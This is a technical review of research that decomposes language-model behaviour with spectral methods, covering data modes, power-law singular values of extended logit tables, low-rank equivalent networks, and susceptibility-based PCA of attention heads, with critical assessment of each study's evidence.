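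The shortened table may not contain valid probabilities either, since its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1. Chen and Murfet therefore look for the valid set of distributions that the kept modes can produce with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the log probability lost by using one distribution in place of another. They call the result the effective true distribution. It exists only if the kept modes can supply a complete distribution for every context. For example, if we keep only the "to" mode in the example above, every table we can build from it gives "Hong" a total probability of zero.

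### The claimed link to model complexity

Chen and Murfet introduced modes to explain a puzzle about the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained model's complexity. The coefficient, λ, describes the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If λ is small, many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the weights don't need to be very precise. Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights drift near their trained values under noisy gradient steps and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

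The theory behind the estimate assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss. This is unlikely to be true of large language models, but the estimates still seem to work. Chen and Murfet suggest that the procedure in effect measures a simplified loss, computed on text without its small modes, and that the trained weights may be closer to a minimum of this loss.

Their main theorem supports a conditional version of this. Suppose that dropping the small modes changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B, wherever the weights drift. Then, with enough data and some further conditions, the estimates from the full and the simplified text are close with high probability. For settings used on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a gradient no longer than 10, the difference is at most about

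100A / (30 − M) + 20B,

where M limits how fast the gradient can change. The theorem requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurement for a large transformer, and the nearest figure they cite, for a small image network, is 150. They suggest that different settings could bring the limit to the same order of magnitude.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the model barely responds to the small modes. Chen and Murfet argue that this is plausible, for instance because a network has limited capacity to memorise rare pairs, but they do not measure A or B in any transformer. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect complexity estimates to be insensitive to fine detail in the text, but it does not establish which details have little effect on a given model. Later work also uses modes to justify applying PCA to a model's responses to changes in its data.

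### The order of learning in transformers

Several recent studies of transformers during training broadly agree with the theory. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of artificial sequences. In some sequences, each token depended only on the previous one, and in others on the previous three. The models learned the two-token statistics reliably even when those sequences were a small part of the mixture. The four-token statistics took more training steps as the mixture became more unbalanced, and a model with internal vectors of 30 numbers never learned them, while all the larger models did. Frequency and capacity both affected what the models learned, as the theory would suggest, but the study measured agreement with n-gram statistics, not with separate components.

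A model that has learned only the large components should also overgeneralise, because it would make the same predictions for words that differ only in the smaller ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found this in transformers trained on artificial grammars. Early in training, the models systematically predicted sequences that never occurred in their data, as if members of a broad category were interchangeable.

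*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that models learn features of natural language in an order that is consistent across training runs. Models learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 steps, finer classes of verbs after that, and dependencies across relative clauses only after step 1,000. This order resembles a progression from large components to small ones. However, the study did not separate the effects of frequency from those of a preference for abstraction, leaving that to future work. Since frequency determines the size of a component, the order is not enough to establish whether component size is the cause.

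Dates based on a model's outputs can also be misleading. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final internal vector and that token's row of weights, and training changes both. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to the one-billion-parameter Pythia model as it was after 1,000 training steps. The model preferred "is" to the correct "are". When they combined the same internal vector with the token weights from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The internal vector already carried useful information about the plural subject, but the early token weights did not turn that information into the right prediction.

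In the Pythia models, the token weights reorganise most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This overlaps with the period when the models' predictions most closely match two- and three-word statistics. He et al. also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the token weights learned. When these weights learned faster, correct answers appeared sooner after the information was available internally, and the final loss changed little. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that part of the timetable comes from the training settings rather than the text.

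Chen and Murfet's formula allows a more direct test, which is to project a model's predictions at any checkpoint onto a mode of the text and compare the result with the mode's singular value. For a fixed pair such as "Hong Kong" in the example, the projection is √q(x) times the probability that the model gives to "Kong" after "Hong", so it rises to √q(x) as the model learns the pair. If the theory also holds for transformers, the projections for modes with large singular values should reach their final values before those for modes with small ones. Chen and Murfet derive the formula but do not apply it to a trained model.

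## The table of histories and continuations

Chen and Murfet's modes describe text, whereas Golowich and colleagues decompose what trained models predict, using a table whose columns cover longer continuations as well as single next tokens. In all five trained models they tested, the singular values fall fast enough to make the table much easier to approximate than a random table or an untrained model's table. But their measurements also show that a close approximation takes hundreds or thousands of components, and they have not named any of them.

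### The rank limit on a single next token

Each logit is the dot product of two vectors of d numbers, the context's final internal vector and the token's weight vector. For N contexts and M tokens, the table of logits is therefore an N × d table multiplied by a d × M table, so its rank is at most d. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck. Log probabilities differ from logits only by a constant in each row, which changes the rank by at most 1. So if the table of a language's true log probabilities has a rank above d + 1, a model of this design must give wrong probabilities for some contexts, however powerful the rest of the network is.

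Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language exceeds the limit. At the time, d was typically in the hundreds, while a vocabulary could have 100,000 tokens. They pointed out that "korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. Many such subtle dependencies, they argued, should add up to a high rank. They also doubted that people could build every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic patterns, since linguists know of no such set. They conceded that this could hardly be proved, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

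Yang and colleagues tested their hypothesis with a model that computes several softmax distributions and averages them. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the internal vectors, so the limit no longer applies. On a standard set of newspaper text, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, so lower is better) from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. The gain fits their hypothesis, but a higher rank may not be the only cause. They mention that averaging also encourages the network to make a discrete choice first, such as a topic, and that this often suits language.

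An outsider can detect the limit from a model's outputs. *ReFoRM Reading Group*, a set of seminar slides by Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, cites an attack that used this limit to extract the complete table of token vectors from two OpenAI models for under $20. However, the limit reveals only how many entries the internal vector has, a number the designers chose. To learn about behaviour, a researcher needs a table that the design does not usefully limit.

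### Adding continuations to the columns

Golowich and colleagues build such a table by dividing the text into a history and a future that follows it. Their extended logit matrix has one row for each history h and one column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. The entry is the centred logit of z after the history and the future together:

entry in row h and column (f, z) = L(z | h followed by f).

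If the futures include every sequence up to some length, the row for h contains everything needed to continue h for that long, because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model has logit rank d if the table has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures.

The invented contexts about the king and the queen fit this layout, and adding a third history shows what a low rank means. Each cell gives the logits of "he", "she" and the full stop.

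| History | Future "said that" | Future "had eaten before" |
|---|---|---|
| The king | 4, −2, −2 | 2, −4, 2 |
| The queen | −2, 4, −2 | −4, 2, 2 |
| The child | 1, 1, −2 | −1, −1, 2 |

The row for the child is the average of the other two, so the table of three histories has rank 2. Someone who knew this could work out the model's predictions after "The child said that" by averaging its logits for the king and the queen, without running the model on that text.

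The new layout also changes what the components describe. The contrast between the pronouns and the full stop is now the same in all three rows, so it depends only on the future. Subtracting the column means would remove it and leave a single component, "he" against "she", the only contrast that depends on the history.

The softmax bottleneck sets no useful limit on the rank of this table. Each future contributes a block of columns with a rank of up to d, the length of the model's internal vector, and different blocks can depend on the history in unrelated ways. With d = 2,000 and 10,000 futures, the limit would be 20 million, far more than the number of rows in any table that Golowich and colleagues computed. They give the extreme example of d = 1, where the logits after every context are multiples of one fixed pattern. The multiple can vary freely with each combination of history and future,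 so the extended table can still have any rank. Mehrotra and colleagues also note that a transformer's extended table need not have a low rank in the worst case. If the tables of real models are close to low rank, training or the language itself must be responsible.

### How the researchers filled the table

With 10,000 histories, 10,000 futures and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would have ten trillion entries. Golowich and colleagues reduced this to about five billion by keeping only 50 tokens for each future. They chose the tokens most likely to follow that future when no history comes before it.

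They cut a 200-character window from each passage and split it at a random point at least 50 characters from the start. For half of the passages they kept the part before the split as a history, and for the other half they kept the part after it as a future. They then joined every history to every future.

Almost every combination is therefore a mismatch, such as the opening of an article on an airfield followed by half a sentence about a singer. Continuations that depend closely on their own history, such as the answer to a question, would be very rare in the table. The selection of tokens has a similar effect. An unusual name in the history is more likely to appear again, but it will seldom be among the 50 most likely tokens after an unrelated future. Golowich and colleagues got similar results with 200 tokens per future and with 50 random ones. But 50 random tokens out of 100,000 would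 hardly ever include the name either, so the table may under-represent the predictions for which the history matters most.

### How fast the singular values fall

In every trained model, the singular values approximately follow a power law, σᵢ ≈ C / i^α, where i is a component's position in the ranking and α measures how quickly the values fall. The tables for Wikipedia had about 10,000 rows, and those for other kinds of text had about 4,000.

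| Model | Text | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | Wikipedia | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b | Wikipedia | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4b | Wikipedia | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1b | Wikipedia | 0.565 |
| Llama-1b | Wikipedia | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1b | Web pages | 0.539 |
| OLMo-1b | Computer code | 0.589 |
| OLMo-1b | Mathematics | 0.590 |
| OLMo-1b | Scientific papers | 0.598 |
| OLMo-1b before training | Wikipedia | 0.374 |

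With an exponent of 0.536, the hundredth singular value is 3.4 times smaller than the tenth, and with 0.374 it is 2.4 times smaller. In a table of independent random numbers of the same shape, all the singular values would be of similar size. The decay does not depend on the transformer design, since Mamba is not a transformer. The design alone does not produce the decay either, since the untrained OLMo-1b has the same design as the trained one.

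The value 1/2 is a threshold. Explained variance depends on the squared singular values, which fall as 1/i^(2α). If α is above 1/2, the sum of these squares stays finite however many terms one adds. For any stated relative error, some fixed number of components is then enough, no matter how large the table. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and a close approximation needs a number of components proportional to the size of the table. All the trained models are above the threshold and the untrained one is below it. (Mehrotra and colleagues give exponents twice as large, such as 1.122 for OLMo-1b, with a threshold of 1, which is the same law stated for squared singular values.)

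Golowich and colleagues are most interested in the table of all plausible histories and futures, which nobody can compute. They expect the law to hold for this table because smaller tables cut from the same data follow almost the same curve. But the smallest has about 2,500 rows, so the evidence covers only a fourfold range in the number of histories.

The exponents are also close to the threshold of 1/2, so a small decrease could take them below it. For OLMo-1b, the exponent was 0.543 with 200 tokens per future and 0.527 with random tokens, against 0.561 in the main table. Golowich and colleagues suggest that these two values may be lower because exponents tend to decrease slightly as tables grow. That explanation doesn't work as stated, because the two tables were smaller than the main one, with about 2,000 and 4,000 histories. If exponents do decrease with table size, it is uncertain whether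 they would stay above 1/2 in larger tables.

### How many components to keep

The exponent determines how much of the table the leading components would hold if the law were exact. These are calculated values, not measurements:

| Exponent | Number of rows | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.374 (OLMo-1b before training) | 10,000 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 0.536 (OLMo-7b) | 10,000 | 38% | 62% | 82% |
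| 0.536 (OLMo-7b) | Endless | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| 0.598 (OLMo-1b, scientific papers) | Endless | 43% | 64% | 77% |

Training clearly concentrates the table's squared size in fewer components. The top 1,000 components of OLMo-7b's table hold 82% of it, while those of a random table with 10,000 rows would hold little more than 10%. But no small group dominates OLMo-7b's table. Components 11 to 100 together hold 24% of the squared size, components 101 to 1,000 hold 21%, and the last 9,000 hold 18%.

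A common way to choose the number of components is to plot the singular values and stop where the curve bends from steep to flat. A power law has no such bend, because on logarithmic axes it is a straight line. Fixed cut-offs don't help much either, because the number they keep depends on how many histories the researcher collected, even though the model is the same. Under OLMo-7b's exponent, the 70% cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima mention would keep about 70 components in a table with 1,000 rows, 240 with 10,000 rows and 800 with 100,000.

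A fixed number of components can in principle approximate an infinite table, but that number can be enormous. At an exponent of 0.536, capturing half the squared size takes about 8,600 components, and capturing 90% takes about 44 trillion. Mehrotra and colleagues write that a constant rank approximates OLMo-1b's table to 99%. "Constant" here means that the rank doesn't depend on the table's size. At the fitted exponent of 0.561, capturing 99% of the squared size would take about 14 quadrillion components. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they extend a line fitted to 10,000 points by many orders of magnitude.

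The real tables may be more concentrated at the top than the idealised law implies, because Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of the fit. If that value were three times what the law predicts, the top ten components of OLMo-7b's table would account for 70% of the squared size instead of 38%. However, we would learn little from this about how histories influence predictions. Golowich and colleagues did not subtract the column means, so the largest component probably consists mainly of what all histories have in common, like the full-stop contrast in the invented table.

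### Errors in the probabilities

Squared error weights all logits equally, but a moderate error in the logit of a token with a probability of one in a billion makes no practical difference to what the model writes. Golowich and colleagues therefore also converted each approximate table back into probabilities and computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution and the approximate one, averaged over all pairs of history and future. An average divergence of 0.1 means the approximation gives tokens drawn from the model's distribution about 10% less probability than the model does, on a geometric average.

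They prove that the average KL divergence is at most half the squared error in the logits per pair. The divergence can be much smaller than this bound, because errors in the logits of unlikely tokens barely affect it. A good imitation of the model may therefore need fewer components than the explained variance suggests. The SVD minimises squared error rather than KL divergence, so another table of the same rank might have a lower KL divergence.

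As the number of components rises from 5 to 500, the KL divergence falls roughly as a power law, and the curve again changes little with the size of the table. For comparison, Golowich and colleagues plot the error of an approximation that ignores the history and predicts from the future alone. The distributions cover only the 50 selected tokens, so the KL divergence does not reflect errors in the probabilities of other tokens.

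They also tracked OLMo-1b through training, using the same 4,000 or so histories and futures at every checkpoint. The KL divergence of the low-rank approximations drops sharply early in training and then rises slowly towards its final value. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar sequence in Pythia, where three simple predictors explain most of the variance early on and less later. Both results may occur because a model that has learned little beyond common words and short phrases should be easy to summarise. Part of the later rise in KL divergence could occur because a model's logits spread out as it becomes more confident, so the same relative error in the logits produces a larger divergence. Golowich and colleagues leave open why the structure appears so early.

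### Whether the relations between histories carry over

If a table has low approximate rank, many of its rows are nearly linear combinations of other rows. For example, the child's row is nearly a linear combination of the king's and the queen's. Such a relation is more interesting if it also holds for futures and models that weren't used to find it.

To test this, Golowich and colleagues made nonsense continuations by shuffling the tokens across all the real ones. They then computed OLMo-1b's table for the same 10,000 histories with each set. Each component of a table assigns a score to every history, so the leading r components define an r-dimensional space of patterns over the histories. For values of r from 10 to 322, the spaces from the two tables overlapped far more than random spaces of the same dimension. What the histories have in common is therefore not specific to sensible continuations.

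The spaces also overlapped strongly between every pair of trained models, including Mamba and the transformers. The untrained OLMo-1b's space overlapped much less with the others, though still a little more than expected by chance. Golowich and colleagues suggest this is because even random weights give similar predictions for two texts that differ by only a token or so.

These tests compare whole spaces, and the components within a space can be rotated freely without changing the space. In the toy table, for example, the "he" and "she" patterns reproduced the table as well as the SVD components did. Two models might therefore share a 100-dimensional space even if none of their individual components match. The tests are good evidence that the leading space reflects something about the histories, but they don't identify the right axes within it.

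Golowich and colleagues also used the relations to generate text. They took 50 new histories from Wikipedia and fitted each one's row as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 others. To generate each token of a 15-token continuation, they added the text written so far to all 40,000 histories, combined the resulting logits with the same weights, and sampled from the result. The KL divergence from OLMo-1b's own predictions, summed over the 15 tokens, averaged 2.85. It rose to 10.79 when they fitted the weights only to the token immediately after each history, so the relations that hold for a single next token are not enough to predict what comes later. For comparison, a version of OLMo-1b from the end of its first stage of training scored 6.46. With shuffled histories and futures, the total was 4.95, still lower than that checkpoint's.

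This test addresses a weakness of the main table because each continuation now follows the history it belongs to. But each imitation used 40,000 weights, and Golowich and colleagues do not report reducing them to a few components first. The result is evidence for linear relations between histories, but not for a small number of factors.

### An equivalent network

A low logit rank also has a consequence for how a model could produce text. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a network that researchers could analyse with ordinary linear algebra. It carries forward a state, which is a vector of d numbers, and has a separate linear update for each possible input. Golowich and colleagues use a version in which the updates can also change with the position t in the text:

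logits of the next token = Bₜx

new state after token z = A(z, t)x

Here x is the current state, A and B are matrices, and softmax is the only nonlinear step. They prove that a language model for texts of a fixed length can take this form with a state of d numbers if and only if its extended table has rank at most d for every split of the text into history and future.

One half of the proof starts from the network, which is in some state x after a history. Each token of the future multiplies x by a matrix, and B turns the result into logits, so for any future the logits are a fixed linear function of x. The table is therefore the product of a table of states with d columns and a table of futures with d rows, and its rank is at most d.

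The other half starts from the table. If its rank is d, one can choose d histories whose rows combine linearly to give every other row, and describe any history by the d weights in its combination. In the invented table, the king has the weights (1, 0), the queen (0, 1) and the child (½, ½). When a token extends a history, a fixed matrix for that token turns the old weights into new ones, so the weights can serve as the network's state. The argument requires centred logits, because turning logits into log probabilities subtracts a term that is not linear in the state.

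The theorem is about exact low rank, but real models are only approximately low-rank. Low rank still allows the effect of a word to depend on everything before it, because each token multiplies the state. Even noisy parity, a task in which changing one relevant bit reverses the prediction, has a logit rank of at most 2.

Remembering text can take more dimensions. To repeat a random string of 20 bits, the network that Golowich and colleagues construct uses a state of 21 numbers. The table of probabilities has a far higher rank, over a million, because each of the 2²⁰ possible strings has its own continuation with probability 1, so no row is a combination of the others. In their December 2025 sequel, they observe a similar pattern in real models. The likely continuations of different histories hardly overlap, so the probabilities show no linear relations, although the logits do.

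### Reconstructing a model from its logits

The sequel examines whether someone could reconstruct a model of low logit rank from its outputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, samples of the model's text are not enough in general. Golowich and colleagues therefore assume that one can request the logits after any chosen text. They give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy.

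The algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a set of test futures. Using only the test futures, it writes the rows of new histories as combinations of the basis rows, then checks these combinations on further futures drawn from the model. If a check fails, the algorithm adds the future that exposed the error to the test set and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the test futures had missed. In a space of d dimensions, this can happen only about d times at each position in the text, so the process must end.

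Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on an eight-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The result produced readable phrases, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". Its rank was 4,000, which is high for such a small model and such simple text.

The guarantee for approximately low-rank models requires the error to shrink in proportion to 1/d^c, for some large constant c, as the rank d increases. When Golowich and colleagues measured a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the average absolute error in the logits fell only as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold requires ten billion times as many components. Mehrotra and colleagues also note that the theorem requires a better approximation than the measurements so far support, and they mention parallel work that relaxes the condition.

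### Compressible without a few dominant factors

A table can be compressible even if no small set of factors explains it. A program can shrink a digital photograph by keeping only the strongest of many wave patterns, but none of those patterns is an object in the picture. Similarly, 1,000 components might reproduce 82% of OLMo-7b's table even if none of them matches an influence that a person could describe. The power law makes a short list of dominant factors less plausible, because it has no gap between a few large components and a negligible remainder.

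A few nameable factors could still account for much of the table if each spanned many components. Topic might be one such factor. Golowich and colleagues found the closest row in the table to each of ten histories from Wikipedia. A passage about an airfield in Nigeria was closest to one about a former air base in Canada, and a passage about a German submarine was closest to one about a German seaplane. Other matches were less obvious, such as a passage on airline deregulation with one on links between Green parties. If topic explains these matches, it would span many components, because there are many topics and each changes the logits in its own way.

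Golowich and colleagues leave extracting concepts from these vectors to future work. Their shared spaces would be a reasonable starting point, because a pattern that appears in several models and with shuffled futures is unlikely to be an accident of one table. A researcher could rotate the components within such a space until the highest-scoring histories share an obvious property, then name the component after it. That property would then have to predict the scores of new histories, including ones edited to change only that property.

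## How attention heads respond to shifts in the data

Golowich and colleagues did not name their components. A component's name is easier to check when the table's columns are model parts whose jobs researchers already know. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a table for a small transformer. Each row is a token in its context, and each column is an attention head, which brings information to each position in the text from selected earlier positions. Each entry measures how the head would respond if that token became slightly more common after that context. One component accounts for only 0.39% of the table's variance but picks out a mechanism that earlier experiments had found in the same model.

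### Susceptibility

Susceptibility is a measure from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation grows with the strength of a weak magnetic field. In a language model, a small change in the text takes the place of the field. Suppose a fraction h of the text comes from a new source, such as legal opinions, and the rest from the original training mixture. For a given head, let φ be the rise in the model's average cross-entropy loss when that head's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. Baker and colleagues average φ over many nearby settings of the weights, counting those that fit the text well more heavily. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as h rises from zero, divided by a constant, nβ, that sets how strongly the average favours a low loss.

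They prove that

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text, at the same weights. The reasoning is short. Adding a little of the new text multiplies the influence of each setting by about exp(−nβhΔL), which for small h is close to 1 − nβhΔL. Settings that do badly on the new text therefore count for less, and the average of φ changes by −nβh times the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβh gives the formula. The covariance involves only the original text mixture, so nobody has to retrain the model.

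To get one row per token, they use a single token in its context as the new text. ΔL is then that token's loss minus the average loss. They estimate the covariance with the kind of noisy drift that researchers use for the local learning coefficient. Each run starts from the trained weights. Each step moves the head's weights slightly to reduce the loss, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. They took 100 samples from each of four runs and recorded the average loss and the loss on each token at every sample.

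An invented example shows what the sign means. Suppose the text has only three tokens, and four sampled settings of one head change the losses as follows:

| Setting | Average loss | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | +3 | +9 | +3 | −3 |
| 4 | +4 | +12 | +4 | −4 |

Relative to the average, token A's loss rises by 2, 4, 6 and 8. The covariance of these numbers with the average loss is 2.5, so token A's susceptibility is −2.5. Token B's is 0 and token C's is +2.5. Damaging the head hurts the prediction of token A more than most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". Token C becomes more likely when the head is damaged, so they say that the head "suppresses" it.

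### Three components in each layer

The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, with no other processing layers. Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens from each of several collections, including computer code, patents, emails and medical abstracts. They made a separate table for each layer, standardised its eight columns and ran a PCA. To name the components, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many followed each of six patterns defined in advance, such as the start of a word or a closing bracket.

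| Component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries |
| Next | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Next again | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching, less clearly |

The largest component has similar loadings on every head, so it describes what the heads in a layer have in common. With equal loadings, a share of 99.14% in layer 1 means that the average correlation between the columns of two heads is about 0.99. In layer 0 the average correlation is about 0.95. Susceptibilities tend to be positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated phrases, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues therefore interpret the component as word segmentation, which means finding where words begin and end.

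Some of this uniformity may come from the way they estimate the covariance. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. They compute most of it from samples in which only the head's weights vary. But for the average of the token's relative loss (its loss minus the average loss), they use samples in which all the network's weights vary. Rearranging their formula gives the ordinary covariance plus an extra term:

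extra term = (average of φ for the head) × (average relative loss when all weights vary − average relative loss when only the head's weights vary).

If disturbing the whole network changes the losses far more than disturbing one head, the second factor is almost the same for every head. The extra term then gives every head the same pattern over tokens, and standardising the columns removes any difference in scale. The signs also fit, because the term is positive for tokens whose predictions get worse by more than average when the whole network is disturbed. These are probably tokens that a trained model predicts well, such as word endings and repeated phrases, since the start of a new word is hard to predict anyway. Baker and colleagues do not report the two terms separately, so the extra term's share of the 99% is unknown. "How much this prediction depends on the trained weights" could be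 as good a name for the component as "word boundaries".

### The induction circuit

An induction circuit is a group of heads that continues a phrase by finding an earlier copy of it. Suppose a patent contains the heading "Prior Art" and the word "Prior" comes up again. In layer 0, a previous-token head has already recorded at the position of "Art" that "Prior" came just before it. In layer 1, an induction head at the second "Prior" attends to that position and raises the probability that "Art" comes next. The circuit can do this for phrases that never occurred in training.

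An earlier study by George Wang and colleagues identified five heads of this kind in the same model, partly by ablation, which means switching a head off and measuring how much worse the model performs. Two are induction heads in layer 1. The other three are in layer 0, where two are previous-token heads and one attends to the current token. The remaining six heads in layer 1, which Wang and colleagues called multigram heads, mainly help with common word sequences.

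The induction component has positive loadings on exactly these five heads and negative loadings on the other eleven. Its scores contrast word endings with induction patterns. Baker and colleagues define an induction pattern as two tokens that have already occurred together in the text, although the second follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

The evidence lies in which heads have positive loadings and which have negative ones. A mix of signs alone is expected, because every component must be at right angles to the larger ones, so once the largest has loadings of the same sign on all heads, every later one must have both signs. The eight heads in a layer can be split into two groups in 127 ways. If all were equally likely, a component would match the known division in one layer less than 1% of the time, and in both layers about once in 16,000. A chance match is more likely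 than this, since the researchers looked at several components and might have noticed a match with some other known group of heads. But they also trained three more models that differed only in their random starting point. Different heads form the induction circuit in each, and in all four models the same component has positive loadings on that circuit. The loadings also changed little when the researchers drew new samples of tokens from the same collections.

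Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, which is true only in relative terms. In layer 1, scores on the uniform component are typically about 16 times as large as scores on the induction component, and for repeated phrases the uniform component tends to be positive for all heads. An induction head can therefore have a positive susceptibility to a repeated phrase, which would count as suppression, but a less positive one than neighbouring heads have. In patent text, susceptibilities to repeated phrases shift upwards for the multigram heads and, to a lesser extent, for one of the two induction heads.

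The evidence for the bracket component is weaker. Closing brackets score clearly negative on it in both layers. Five heads load positively on it, and the earlier ablation study had linked three of them to closing brackets. A fourth seems to specialise in phrases such as verbs with particles, and Baker and colleagues call its role unclear.

### Why a small component can matter

In layer 1, even a cut-off at 99% of the variance would keep only the uniform component and discard the induction circuit, the clearest match with a known mechanism in the analysis. A component's share of the variance does not measure how much the model's predictions would worsen without the mechanism behind it.

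A component's share of the variance also depends on which other components are counted. A researcher studying how heads differ can leave out the uniform component, which all the heads share. The induction component then explains 45% of the remaining variance in layer 1 and 39% in layer 0, making it the largest in both. A 0.39% share of the total variance is therefore small mainly because the heads have so much in common.

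This doesn't show that small components are generally important. With eight columns, there were only eight components to inspect, and ablation had already identified the heads to look for. A researcher who distrusted explained variance would have to examine thousands of unnamed components in Golowich and colleagues' tables, without a comparable list of known mechanisms.

### What a first-order response leaves out

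A susceptibility is the slope of a head's response at the point where no new text has been added. Suppose a head's true response to a fraction h of new text is h + 10h². Its susceptibility is 1, which predicts a response of 0.1 when a tenth of the text is new, but the true response is 0.2. If the response were 10h² alone, the susceptibility would be zero and the table would show no effect.

The slope for a whole collection is exactly the average of the slopes for its tokens. If a head responded only when code and legal opinions were added together, it would have a susceptibility of zero to each, and the table would miss the response. Baker and colleagues compared average token susceptibilities with susceptibilities estimated by mixing in 10% of a collection. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope of the fitted line was 9.8, close to the 10 the theory predicts. Both estimates use the same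 covariance at the original weights, so their agreement is good evidence about the quality of the sampling but does not test whether a model retrained on the new mixture would respond in proportion.

Ablation, which is a large change to a head, can give different results from susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues compared token susceptibilities with the effect of ablation for two heads and two collections, and found almost no correlation. The two methods agree on which heads belong to the induction circuit but disagree about individual predictions. Baker and colleagues also found no simple relation between a head's susceptibilities and the tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers, so "expression" and "suppression" should not be read as describing what the head adds to the output.

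Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as their main limitation. Successive samples resemble one another, and nobody yet understands well how the step size and other settings affect the estimates. The method also needs separate samples for every head. Computing them for all 384 heads cost about $2,000 per checkpoint for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. For larger models, they worry more about the analysis than the cost, because they do not expect PCA alone to find the interesting structure in models that have learned more complex patterns.

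### Waves from gradual change

As a further check, Baker and colleagues measured each head's susceptibility to each collection at 29 checkpoints during training and ran a PCA on the results, with a row for each collection at each checkpoint and a column for each of the 16 heads. The first three components explain 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The first again has similar loadings for all heads. The second has strong loadings on the six multigram heads and strong loadings of the opposite sign on a previous-token head. They take this as support for their earlier separation of multigram heads from induction heads.

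When the rows of a table follow one another in time, however, PCA can produce striking patterns from gradual change alone. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows this with 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A random walk has no stages and no goal. Yet if n is the total number of steps, its score on component k after t steps is proportional to

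cos(πkt / n).

The largest component of a long random walk traces half a cosine wave, and the next traces a full one. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Someone who didn't know the data came from a random walk might think the curve showed a process that develops in one direction, reaches a turning point and reverses. The components also appear to summarise the data well, since the three largest explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

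Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that smooth signals and time-shifted copies of one signal, like random walks, give wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that very different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to tell what caused a component.

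Time shifts are especially relevant to a training run, because heads may go through the same change at slightly different moments. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works out the effect for brain cells. If cell i follows a shared signal z(t) with strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the rate of change of z. A single signal thus produces two patterns in time, z and z′. The pattern z′ separates cells that respond early from cells that respond late, even though they all do the same thing. By the same argument, a component of the training run could divide attention heads by when they learned rather than by what they learned.

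This cannot explain the induction component, because the table behind it comes from a single checkpoint and so doesn't track change over time. But it does weaken the training run as an independent check. The training-run components also reproduce only part of the earlier result. The two induction heads load on the smallest of the three components, but the current-token head from the same circuit loads on it with the opposite sign. A stricter test would run the same PCA on simulated heads that drift just as smoothly but have no functions. A turning point in the wave could still mark a real stage of learning, for example if it coincided with a sudden improvement on repeated phrases.

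### Hundreds of groups instead of a few components

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model. Their table had 780,000 rows, 60,000 from each of 13 collections, and 32 columns for different parts of the model. The largest component explained 71% of the variance. They subtracted each row's mean, which in effect removed this component. They then looked for groups of tokens with similar rows instead of ranking the remaining components.

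A table with 32 columns has at most 32 components, however many patterns the model has learned, but it can contain hundreds of groups because their directions don't have to be at right angles. Gordon and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect groups. They write each token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes that Chen and Murfet defined for text. If two tokens follow their contexts mainly because of the same mode, and the model responds strongly to that mode, their rows should be close together. They cannot test this directly because nobody fully knows the modes of real text.

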